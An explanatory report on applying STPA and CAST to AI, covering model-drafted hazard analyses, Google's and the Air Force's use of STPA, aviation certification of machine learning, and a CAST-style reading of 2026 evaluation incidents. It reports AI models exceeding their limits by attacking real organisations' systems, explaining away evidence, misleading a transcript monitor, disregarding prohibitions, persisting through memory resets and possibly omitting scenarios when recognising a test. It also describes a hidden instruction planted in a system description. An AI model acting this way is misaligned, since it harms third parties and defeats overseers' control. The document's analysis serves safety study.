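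A language model can draft such entries quickly, but whether this saves labour depends on how long people take to check them. Reading the 5,138 candidate requirements that Hong and colleagues got from an automated STPA tool would take about 86 hours at one a minute. According to *The Competence Shadow* (2026), some vendors and consultants claim that AI cuts certification effort by 60 to 80 per cent. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also expect their software to save engineers time but report no timings.

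### Drafting, checking and tracing

In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' framework, engineers do the first two steps of STPA themselves, then give the model the losses, the hazards, a picture of the control structure and a few examples. The model drafts unsafe control actions, and an engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds others. The model then drafts loss scenarios from the corrected list, which the engineer also reviews. The framework stores every item as a code object linked to related items, so engineers can automatically trace a requirement back to a loss.

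The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, leaves more of the drafting to the model but restricts it more tightly. The model also proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. Other fixed checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and standards missing from a reference list. The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

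The slots address a known weakness of language models. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of how well models predict harm from an AI agent's actions, found that models did worst on risks that arise from a failure to act. GPT-4o gave good answers in only 23.3 per cent of those cases. A slot for "not provided" makes the model address the omission, though its answer may still be poor.

A smaller model can do part of a hazard analysis. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (2025), Martins, da Silva and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to extract losses, hazards and constraints from concepts of operations, and a separate program to find errors in them. The Llama model scored 80 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and false items. The error-finding program classified sentences as correct or incorrect with 89 per cent accuracy. However, 99 of the 134 documents in the dataset were AI-generated,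 so the F1 score may partly measure how well one model imitates another.

### Fifty scenarios for a wheel brake

To test their framework, Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for the aircraft wheel brake in the *STPA Handbook*. People familiar with STPA then labelled the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
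| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The 98 per cent score for loss scenarios is too high. The researchers had given the model the aircraft's hazards along with hazards from other examples in the handbook, including a satellite and a nuclear plant. Twenty-two of the 50 scenarios concerned these extra hazards. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is unrelated to an aircraft's brakes. The annotators accepted all 22 as correct and useful, although the researchers had defined an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system. Counting those 22 as incorrect lowers the score to 54 per cent.

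Some of the remaining entries are also poor. In one scenario, structural failure of a wing leads to loss of the airframe's integrity, which is little more than the hazard restated. Another entry links an unsafe control action, failing to engage the automatic brakes, to aircraft flying too close together.

Nobody compared GPT-4o's output with a full expert list, so the test doesn't measure what the model missed. The handbook is also public, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have been in the model's training data.

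The model did better at tracing hazards to losses. Across 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five systems, it found every link in the handbook and proposed nine more. At least one of the nine was a link the handbook should have included, between needless radiation exposure of a non-patient and physical injury. Parts of the test were easy, such as the military aviation example, where 19 of the 21 pairs were linked and answering "yes" every time would have earned the same score. Still, models are a sensible tool for suggesting links, because an engineer can reject a false one in seconds.

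### Five models with the same instructions

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared models from five developers on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. Every model received the same system descriptions and rules.

| Model | Slots for unsafe control actions, average per system | Commands this implies | Standard STPA themes covered, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
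| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 91 | 23 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 | 11.7 |

For the same machines, Claude Sonnet 4 listed about four times as many commands in its control structures as GPT-4o did. The program creates four slots for each command, so Claude Sonnet 4 also had about four times as many slots. The program can guarantee that no slot is skipped, but only for commands that the model included in the control structure. An engineer with limited time would do better to check the control structure than to read the entries.

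Individual models were much more consistent when the researchers repeated the analyses with different random settings. The number of entries usually varied by no more than 12 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number every time. No safety engineers scored the results, and the themes come from a keyword search, so neither column shows how many of the 183 entries were right or which hazards all five models missed.

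Detailed instructions seem to help. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to tempt a tool into errors, such as inventing a safety standard. Adding 21 rules specific to hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The researchers also wrote the rules and the scoring guide, so the gain may be smaller on somebody else's test.

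### Comparisons with expert analyses

Early trials of unaided chatbots went badly. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave the newest ChatGPT as of June 2024 the STPA handbook and used deliberately simple prompts to ask for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. It first listed component failures, such as a faulty thermal control system, instead of states of the whole satellite. It took two hours and 22 prompts to produce two acceptable hazards, about ten times longer than Thomas estimates a person would need. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had found that ChatGPT was unreliable alone but might outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, tried ChatGPT and Gemini on both STPA and FRAM and reported that neither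 built properly on its own earlier answers.

Later results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini a diagram of a chemical process and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently use the right vocabulary and still get the process wrong. The models also relied too much on procedural safeguards, which Leveson ranks as the weakest kind of control.

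Counting agreement between two lists is difficult for the same reason. An early version of the July 2026 tool matched items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement between models that had merely given the same controllers different names. Its replacement compares words, but its match rate is still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. Similarly, two entries that describe one hazard in different words can count as two discoveries.

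The largest of these tests uses newer models but a different method. Carmakers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether people could avoid the harm). A fixed table converts the three ratings into a risk class. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all involving a car that accelerates or applies torque when it shouldn't. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,000 of the cases.

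The best F1 score for the risk class was 0.261 out of 1, averaged so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A few simple rules based on facts such as speed and weather scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 24 to 53 per cent, the highest in the test. But across all nine models, it also raised the share of genuine risks placed in the lowest class, where no special safety measures apply, from 15 to 41 per cent. Placing more cases in the lowest class can improve accuracy because that class is common, so a team that chose its prompt by accuracy alone would have chosen the more dangerous one.

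Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at describing hazards than at rating them. This holds for naming the people at risk, where most scores were close to perfect, but not for describing the chain of events leading to the accident, where no model scored above 0.20 out of 1. The marking may partly explain these low scores. In one printed example, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road, but the accompanying scenario summary does not mention a slope.

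Keeping people involved at each stage helps. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a process in which engineers review the system description before the model proposes any hazards. In a small manufacturing case, this process produced a better list of hazards than a plain chatbot and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but the list was less complete than the experts' own. Input quality also matters. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports 70 to 90 per cent accuracy for automated FMEA, but markedly worse results from badly drawn diagrams.

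Newer models have succeeded even GPT-5.5, so the exact scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The faults in the tests will remain a problem for longer, especially the practice of counting plausible entries without checking for missing ones.

### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

A tool that influences which hazards engineers examine is itself relevant to safety. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* therefore treats the tool as the system under analysis. Its controllers include the language model, the automatic checks, the block on exporting reports and the engineer on call. Their commands include generating hazards, accepting a system description and overriding the block. The researchers checked these commands for the four types of unsafe control action and derived eight rules for running the tool.

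One hazard is an unlogged call to the model. If an engineer later finds a faulty constraint, there may be no way to tell which model or version wrote it, or which other analyses need rechecking. The remedy is to record every call. To protect confidential data, however, the tool by default saves only a hash of each prompt and response, which is a short code calculated from the text. Engineers can use a hash to check that a saved copy is unaltered, but not to recover a response that nobody saved. The logging rule requires enough information to reconstruct the exchange, so it conflicts with the confidentiality rule.

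Another hazard is a tampered system description. Suppose the description of the delivery drone contains a hidden instruction to treat the detector's reports as always correct. A model that followed it would write no scenario in which the detector misses a child, yet its analysis would look complete. The tool's rules require it to treat the description as data, ignore any instructions inside it and report them to the engineer. The researchers also call for checks on where the description came from, which would help against an attacker who deletes a component instead of adding an instruction.

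The researchers say that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered all eight rules when they analysed the tool, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini recovered three. This result is partly circular, because the models' instructions already contained the eight rules. The run without any rules is better evidence, and in that run the weaker pair still touched on six of the eight topics, though the average over three repeats was just under five.

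Thomas had applied the same idea to the human reviewer in 2024. In that sketch, the reviewer is the controller, ChatGPT is the controlled process, and accepting wrong or incomplete results is an unsafe control action. A reviewer might do so because too many results arrive at once, because ChatGPT's output confidently states that it has checked them, or because its mistakes differ from those people usually make. None of the eight rules deals with an overloaded reviewer. The tool prompts the engineer to review each section, but the prompts don't provide the time needed to read 183 entries.

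### Shared blind spots

A model that analyses an AI agent may overlook the same things as the agent. For example, if a coding agent tends to leave out a limit on login time, a hazard analysis written by the same model might not mention the missing limit.

The evidence for this comes from related tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models and experts to identify the limitations of cancer research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts' answers differed and complemented each other. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models gave cybersecurity risks an average rating of 1.94, against 3.60 from human assessors. The human assessors may have been too pessimistic, but if the models were wrong, they were wrong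 in the same direction, so a vote among them would not have corrected the error.

Consistency therefore has a drawback, because repeating an analysis finds more hazards only if the runs miss different ones. If a model misses a random 30 per cent of hazards on each run, three runs together miss less than 3 per cent, but if it misses the same hazards every time, three runs still miss 30 per cent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that experts simulated by a language model disagreed less than human experts did, but the study could not establish whether this reflected genuine agreement or a lack of diversity.

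People can also miss hazards that the model left out, as Carlucci and colleagues warned about their own model-drafted scenarios. *The Competence Shadow* cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Engineers can reduce the risk with little effort by listing hazards themselves before they read the model's list.

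An experiment could separate shared blind spots from ordinary lack of skill. It would need several agents built on model A and several built on model B. Red teams would first find real weaknesses in each agent and keep them secret. Both models and some human teams would then analyse all the agents from the same descriptions, several times each. These invented results show the pattern to look for:

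| Analyst | Weaknesses found in agents built on A | Weaknesses found in agents built on B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% |
| Human teams | 60% | 60% |

Here, each model does worse on agents built from itself. If model A had found 50 per cent in both columns and model B 70 per cent in both, A would be the weaker analyst overall. The secret list should also include weaknesses in the surrounding organisation, such as a missing feedback channel, because a shared blind spot should affect these much less. To measure the gain in speed, the researchers would have to time the work until a person had finished removing false and duplicate entries.

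If the gap were large, a company could have another developer's model analyse its agents, although models trained on much the same text may share some blind spots. The experiment would be less informative about a model that left something out on purpose. The talk *STPA & AI Control* describes an untrusted agent that saves information in local files to keep it through a memory reset. A copy of that agent working as the analyst would have a reason not to list this scenario, and if it recognised the experiment as a test, it might list the scenario there but omit it from real analyses.

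## Use in organisations and lessons from incidents

Google and the US Air Force have gone beyond trials of these methods and trained their staff in them. Google's engineers use STPA to find flaws that could cause outages, and the Air Force uses a version of STPA-Sec to protect its missions from cyber attack. After an incident, investigators can use CAST, which is based on the same accident model as STPA.

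### Google's quota outage

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, have long used error budgets, which allow each service a small amount of failure. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024), Falzone and Treynor Sloss explain that the acceptable rate of some losses, such as a privacy breach or the destruction of customers' data, is zero. The engineers' usual diagrams showed how data moved between programs but not what each program was responsible for. In a diagram with more than 100 parts, it was hard to know where to start looking for flaws.

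Their main example is an outage in 2021. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer reduces any quota that a service consistently leaves partly unused. Reducing a quota is an unsafe control action if the service needs more than it has left. The outage developed in five steps:

1. The rightsizer received a figure for a critical service's resource use that was far too low.
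2. Working as designed, it calculated a much smaller quota.
3. A safety delay held back the change for several weeks so that somebody could stop it.
4. Nobody received a message that the change was pending.
5. The new quota took effect and caused a significant outage.

The delay gave people weeks to act while the system was in a hazardous state, but they lacked the information they needed. One message to the right person could have prevented the loss. Google's engineers had worked hard on the rule for adjusting quotas but understood less about the complicated calculation that supplied it with data. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that engineers working on other systems also often understand the feedback less well than the commands.

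The article doesn't make clear whether the engineers analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage. If after, they already knew to examine the usage figure, so the example is more useful as an illustration of STPA than as a test of it.

### Counting outages that did not happen

Google's first results came from a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and judged that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Nobody can test that judgement directly, and the engineers were assessing their own analysis.

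According to the USENIX article, Google had used STPA on some of its most complex systems by 2024. Each analysis took weeks of engineering time, and together they revealed hundreds of scenarios that engineers could address before an outage, some with quick patches and others through planned redesign. Klein says in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (2025) that using the method during design prevented major incidents and saved months of rework.

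The number of scenarios is a poor measure of the benefit, because it depends on how likely each one was. Suppose that Google fixed 300 scenarios. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing an outage in a given year, the fixes would prevent about three outages a year:

300 × 0.01 = 3

If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, they would prevent about one every 33 years:

300 × 0.0001 = 0.03

Google's accounts don't include outage rates from before and after the analyses. Even a fall in outages would be hard to attribute to STPA, since the company also improves its services in many other ways. Google could measure the effect of STPA better by choosing 40 similar services, using it to analyse a random 20 first, and comparing serious incidents in the two groups over the next two years. Engineers would need to keep working on the other 20 as usual, so that the comparison was between STPA and ordinary practice.

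Google's engineers also chose which examples to present, and they would have had less reason to present a six-week analysis that found nothing important.

Google has kept using STPA, which suggests that its engineers consider it worth their time. Two Google employees and an MIT researcher taught a practical session on it at a workshop in March 2026, according to their slides, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026). The Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes how the company is adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

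### The Air Force's mission maps

The US Air Force uses Functional Mission Analysis for Cyber (FMA-C), which Young derived from STPA-Sec. It is meant to keep a mission going during a cyber attack, even if some computers fail. Analysts map the mission's tasks, how they depend on one another, and which people, data and systems support them. A commander can then decide which systems to defend first and what to do if they stop working.

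Air Force Space Command was an early user of functional mission analysis. Its teams applied the method to how they flew satellites, according to the military communications association AFCEA. The Air Force then made it the baseline method for all its new Mission Defense Teams, small units that protect particular weapon systems from cyber attack. Its chief information officer also required all the service's cyber professionals to learn it. The source for both requirements is a biography of Young published by Sustainability Leaders Network. The requirements show how widely the Air Force intended to use the method, but not how well people used it.

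An independent study by the research organisation RAND, *Wing-Level Mission Assurance for a Cyber-Contested Environment* (Snyder, Mayer and colleagues, 2021), gives a less favourable picture. It drew on 37 interviews at 16 Air Force wings and similar units. The researchers judged FMA-C sound, but they had developed a similar method and so were already sympathetic to the approach. Members of the Mission Defense Teams said the training had shifted their thinking from protecting computers to protecting the mission, but they found it nearly useless for mapping their own wing's mission. One team remarked that its wing had "more than elevators", referring to the course's example of lifts opening and closing.

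Snyder and colleagues found several reasons for the difficulty. The course lasted about a week, whereas a realistic exercise would have taken months. Teams had no well-worked example to copy and nobody to call when they got stuck. A lieutenant usually led the team, and most members had installed and maintained computer networks but had no experience of military operations. They could learn the method fairly easily, but they didn't know the mission well enough to apply it.

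The researchers therefore recommended giving the work to a group led by at least a lieutenant colonel, with members who understood operations. The Mission Defense Teams would advise this group but no longer run the analysis. Visiting experts would help each wing with its first map, which is much harder to make than to maintain. Commanders would get an hour or two of training in how to use the results.

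Nobody had a good measure of whether the maps improved security. Wings received little guidance on what they were supposed to achieve, and there was no evident formal check on the quality of a finished map. One commander asked of the Mission Defense Teams, "How do I know they are effective?" Snyder and colleagues believe that FMA-C, done properly, could probably stop an attack as well planned as Stuxnet, but this is an expert judgement about a known attack. A stronger test would be to have a red team attack wings with and without completed maps and measure how much of each mission continued.

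The interviews date from the first half of 2020, when many of the teams were new, and the researchers caution against generalising from them to the whole Air Force. AFCEA reports that the Air Force has added formal training for the teams at two bases. Still, requiring people to use a method evidently does little good if they lack time, examples and knowledge of the system.

### What machine-learning practitioners expected

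For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry who build machine-learning products. They asked how the interviewees managed social and ethical risks, and for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. Existing practice was disjointed and inconsistent. The researchers concluded that either method could give it a structure, but that both would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Pace was also the interviewees' main worry.

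Each analysis in the study of image generators took 10 to 12 hours, which a company could easily spend once. If it changed the model every month, it would also need a way to decide which parts of the analysis to repeat. Both studies predate the widespread use of AI agents, and first reactions to a method are a weaker guide than experience of using it.

### How CAST works

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. Investigators first establish the events, the loss, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it. They then draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right given the information available. Next they look for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or pressure to save money. Finally,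 they make recommendations and assign someone to check that they work.

In the quota outage, an investigator who stopped at the first fault might fix only the usage calculation. With CAST, the investigator would also ask why the designers of the delay had not arranged for anyone to be notified of a pending change. Notifying someone would also help with wrong quotas that had other causes. Google says it uses CAST to improve its incident reviews, and has published an example about misnamed cities on Google Maps.

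Hindsight is the main danger in any investigation, because a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds at the time. Asking why a decision made sense to the person who made it reduces the temptation to blame someone, but investigators still know the outcome and may focus on the controls connected with it.

### AI models on the real internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January.

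In each case, the model's exercise was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

Anthropic's first account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluding that the models had also shown biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly to complete their task. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

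The following analysis is an interpretation that applies CAST's questions to Anthropic's published accounts. Anthropic did not use CAST itself. The loss is unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and data. The hazard is that a model without its usual safeguards against misuse can act on systems outside the exercise.

| Controller | What it did | Its process model | Feedback it lacked or misread |
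|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular's test staff | Ran the tests without checking every route to the internet | The environment was sealed | A connection test beforehand and an alarm during the run |
| The AI model | Attacked systems outside the exercise | The systems were simulated, or were real but part of the exercise | A list of permitted targets, and signs that the systems were real |
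| Anthropic's monitoring staff | Generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs | Tests with fictional targets posed little risk | Complaints from the organisations affected |
| Anthropic's training staff | Chose a version of one model that had less training in accepting failure | The two versions behaved much alike | A test resembling the exercises that went wrong |

### One false belief, passed from people to the model

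The first two rows of the table involve the same error. The staff believed that the environment was sealed, and the model's instructions stated this as fact. When the model later came across real systems, its overseers had already told it that these systems could not be real.

Anthropic now advises its test partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In STAMP terms, the old sentence was feedback about the state of the system, which a configuration error could make misleading. The new one is a constraint on the model, and it still applies after such an error. The constraint is a weak control, however, because some models in later simulated tests found reasons to disregard explicit prohibitions.

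The false statement also did not affect every model in the same way. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which helps distinguish a wrong process model from bad decision rules. If a model attacks only because it misunderstands its surroundings, correcting that misunderstanding should stop the attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented this incident.

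Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the environment was real made it mention possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its decision rules therefore seem to have been at fault as well as its process model, and better information alone would not have reliably fixed the problem.

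A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later reversed that conclusion and stopped its attack. In July Anthropic gave this as a reason for cautious optimism, but the model continued its attack in most later reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

These experiments show which changes in the evidence altered the models' behaviour, and engineers can use those results without knowing what the models believed. The experiments don't establish what the models believed, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

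### Months without a warning

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. But there was no live monitoring, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. The fourth incident went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic started looking only because another company had announced a similar problem, so the feedback that prompted the search came from outside its own control structure.

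This had seemed acceptable because a test range that contains only fictional companies has nothing in it to steal. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The company had protected the places where it kept valuable things, but the danger in these tests came from the model itself.

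Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the records of the incidents. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's statements that everything was simulated misled it. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor could leave other harms undetected. In the research model's incident, the same monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm. It would be safer to use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that receives only the actions, and to investigate an alarm from either. This would produce more false alarms, but a mistaken account of the model's surroundings in its reasoning would not be enough to stop both monitors from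 raising an alarm.

### A training decision that looked harmless

The last row of the table covers events before the tests. Anthropic had built some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy.

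Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8. The company has not identified a single root cause. The training staff had feedback at the time, but their tests did not include an impossible exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real.

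In a simulated copy of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to judge how dangerous the newer models' harmful runs are, because those models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. A realistic test has to make a model unsure whether the people it could hurt exist, without putting real people at risk.

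### Which controls would have helped

The strongest remedy in Leveson's ranking is to remove the connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It now asks partners to seal the environments by default, check them before every evaluation and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Live monitors, which rank lower, block attempts to leave the environment. They also end the run and alert a person.

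Isolation alone is not enough, because some tests deliberately give the model internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one such test. The control in that situation has to distinguish permitted targets from all others, which is much harder than blocking every connection.

Nearly every flaw in the table comes from Anthropic's own reports, so this reading does not show that CAST would have found more than the company did. CAST mainly helped to organise the flaws and to separate false information from bad decisions. The reading also does not show that an earlier STPA would have prevented the incidents. "The staff start a test while the internet connection is open" is an obvious unsafe control action now, but an analyst in 2025 might have accepted the statement that the environment was sealed. A full CAST would also cover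 managers, Irregular's internal decisions and regulators, and would need interviews with the people involved.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants them to establish what motives drove an agent's behaviour and how training produced them. CAST investigators would ask such questions about the AI, treating it as one of several controllers, but they would need access to the model and its training data to answer them.

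Incident investigators would also need trustworthy records. METR examined the Hugging Face incident over six days at OpenAI, and 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but an investigator should still compare the transcripts with network logs that the model could not alter.

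Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of all four incidents. The investigation could also help test CAST. One team could apply CAST to Anthropic's September account without seeing METR's findings, while a second team spent the same time on an ordinary incident review. Both teams would have the same benefit of hindsight, and their results could be checked against METR's findings, although these would be an incomplete reference.

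## What standards and laws accept as assurance

Google chose to use STPA, and no rule prevented it from using another method. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must convince a regulator that a new airliner is safe before the aircraft can carry passengers. The regulator expects kinds of evidence that the industry agreed on long before anyone proposed using neural networks in cockpits.

### Aircraft: the worse the failure, the more work

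Engineers usually assess an aircraft's systems using the guideline ARP 4761, the source of the wheel-brake example. They rate the worst effect of losing each function or having it act wrongly, then use fault trees and similar analyses to show that the design meets the limit for that severity. For software they follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Regulators accept both as ways of complying with the law but require neither. A company that prefers another method has to persuade the regulator that the alternative is as good.

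| Worst effect of a failure | Limit for a large aircraft, per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition, shown to affect the decision by itself |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision, with each outcome |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | No fixed limit | D | No coverage required |
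| None | None | E | DO-178C requires nothing further |

The software's level determines how thoroughly developers must write requirements, review code, run tests and keep records. The regulator accepts this work in place of a measured failure rate. Nobody tests Level A software for a billion hours, which would take one computer about 114,000 years.

The amount of work therefore depends on the severity rating, which can be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program could push the nose down in response to a single faulty angle sensor. Boeing rated an unintended push as no worse than hazardous because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. The American regulator certified the aircraft, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. More thorough code testing would not have corrected the assumption about the pilots.

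### Why code coverage reveals little about a neural network

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during testing. Suppose the delivery drone's software may give the "descend" command only if the satellite position matches the order, the marker matches the order, and the detector reports "clear". These three conditions can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, but Level A testers need only four of them. In one test, all three conditions hold. In each of the other three, only one condition fails, a different one each time, which shows that this condition alone can prevent the descent.

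Code coverage is useful because a programmer wrote each line for a reason. If tests based on the requirements never reach a line, engineers can find out whether the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests run, does not show how thoroughly an image detector has been tested. The detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel by learned numbers, adds up the results and repeats the process through many layers. It runs the same instructions for every photograph, so one picture of an empty lawn can produce nearly complete coverage. Replacing all the learned numbers with random ones would ruin the detector but leave the coverage figure unchanged.

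Testers could instead count how many of the network's internal units, or neurons, become active during testing. But no requirement corresponds to a particular neuron, so they cannot work out from an inactive neuron which kind of photograph is missing.

A neural network with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time. The difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict its answer to a slightly different picture, so repeating a successful test doesn't show what would happen if the sun moved behind a cloud. Some descriptions of the problem blame randomness instead. For example, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European aviation standards group on AI, calls such systems "fundamentally non-deterministic".

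### Evidence about data and the operational design domain

Aviation engineers normally divide a requirement for the aircraft into requirements for each system, and then for each part of the software. In a paper for other regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says these requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a component that learned from data. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers collected, selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent real operation, and how well the model performs in conditions absent from its training.

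All of this depends on the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed and argued to work safely. For the drone, these might include daylight, moderate wind and certain kinds of garden. Without a description of these conditions, nobody could tell whether a set of test photographs was representative.

Suppose that the drone's developers want evidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. They test it on 3,000 independent photographs of people, and it misses none. A detector that really missed one person in 1,000 would do this well by luck only about one time in 20:

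0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This is good evidence about the average photograph, but not about photographs of a child in dark clothes lying in the shade. If one in 1,000 test photographs shows such a child, the test set contains about three of them. A detector that misses half of all such children would still recognise all three in one test out of eight.

The developers could therefore divide the domain into three kinds of light, four kinds of ground, three postures and two levels of contrast between clothing and ground:

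3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations

Testing each of the 72 combinations to the same standard, with 3,000 photographs each, would take 216,000 photographs. If one of the four kinds of ground is snow and the company decides not to fly over it, the total falls to 162,000, but the drone must then recognise and avoid snow, which requires separate evidence. Thousands of photographs from the same few gardens would not be independent, however many combinations they covered.

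This evidence is much more informative than code coverage, but someone has to think of the categories, as with STPA's tables. Sorting photographs by light, ground, posture and clothing would not prompt anyone to include thin cables.

### Aviation's unfinished rules

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a new standard would need to allow learned components in safety-critical systems. The standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is still a draft. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026. It expects an analysis in June 2027 of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

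EASA proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third version of its guidance in June 2026. The guidance distinguishes systems that assist people from those that act under human supervision or with little supervision. There is demand for the rules because conventional engineering cannot readily handle some tasks. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the examples of perception in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

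EASA's position on tools also applies to language models that draft hazard analyses. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that it can be relied on. Otherwise, the evidence must be proportionate to the risk. A company whose engineers only skimmed the model's entries would have a weak case for not qualifying it.

### Cars that cause harm without a fault

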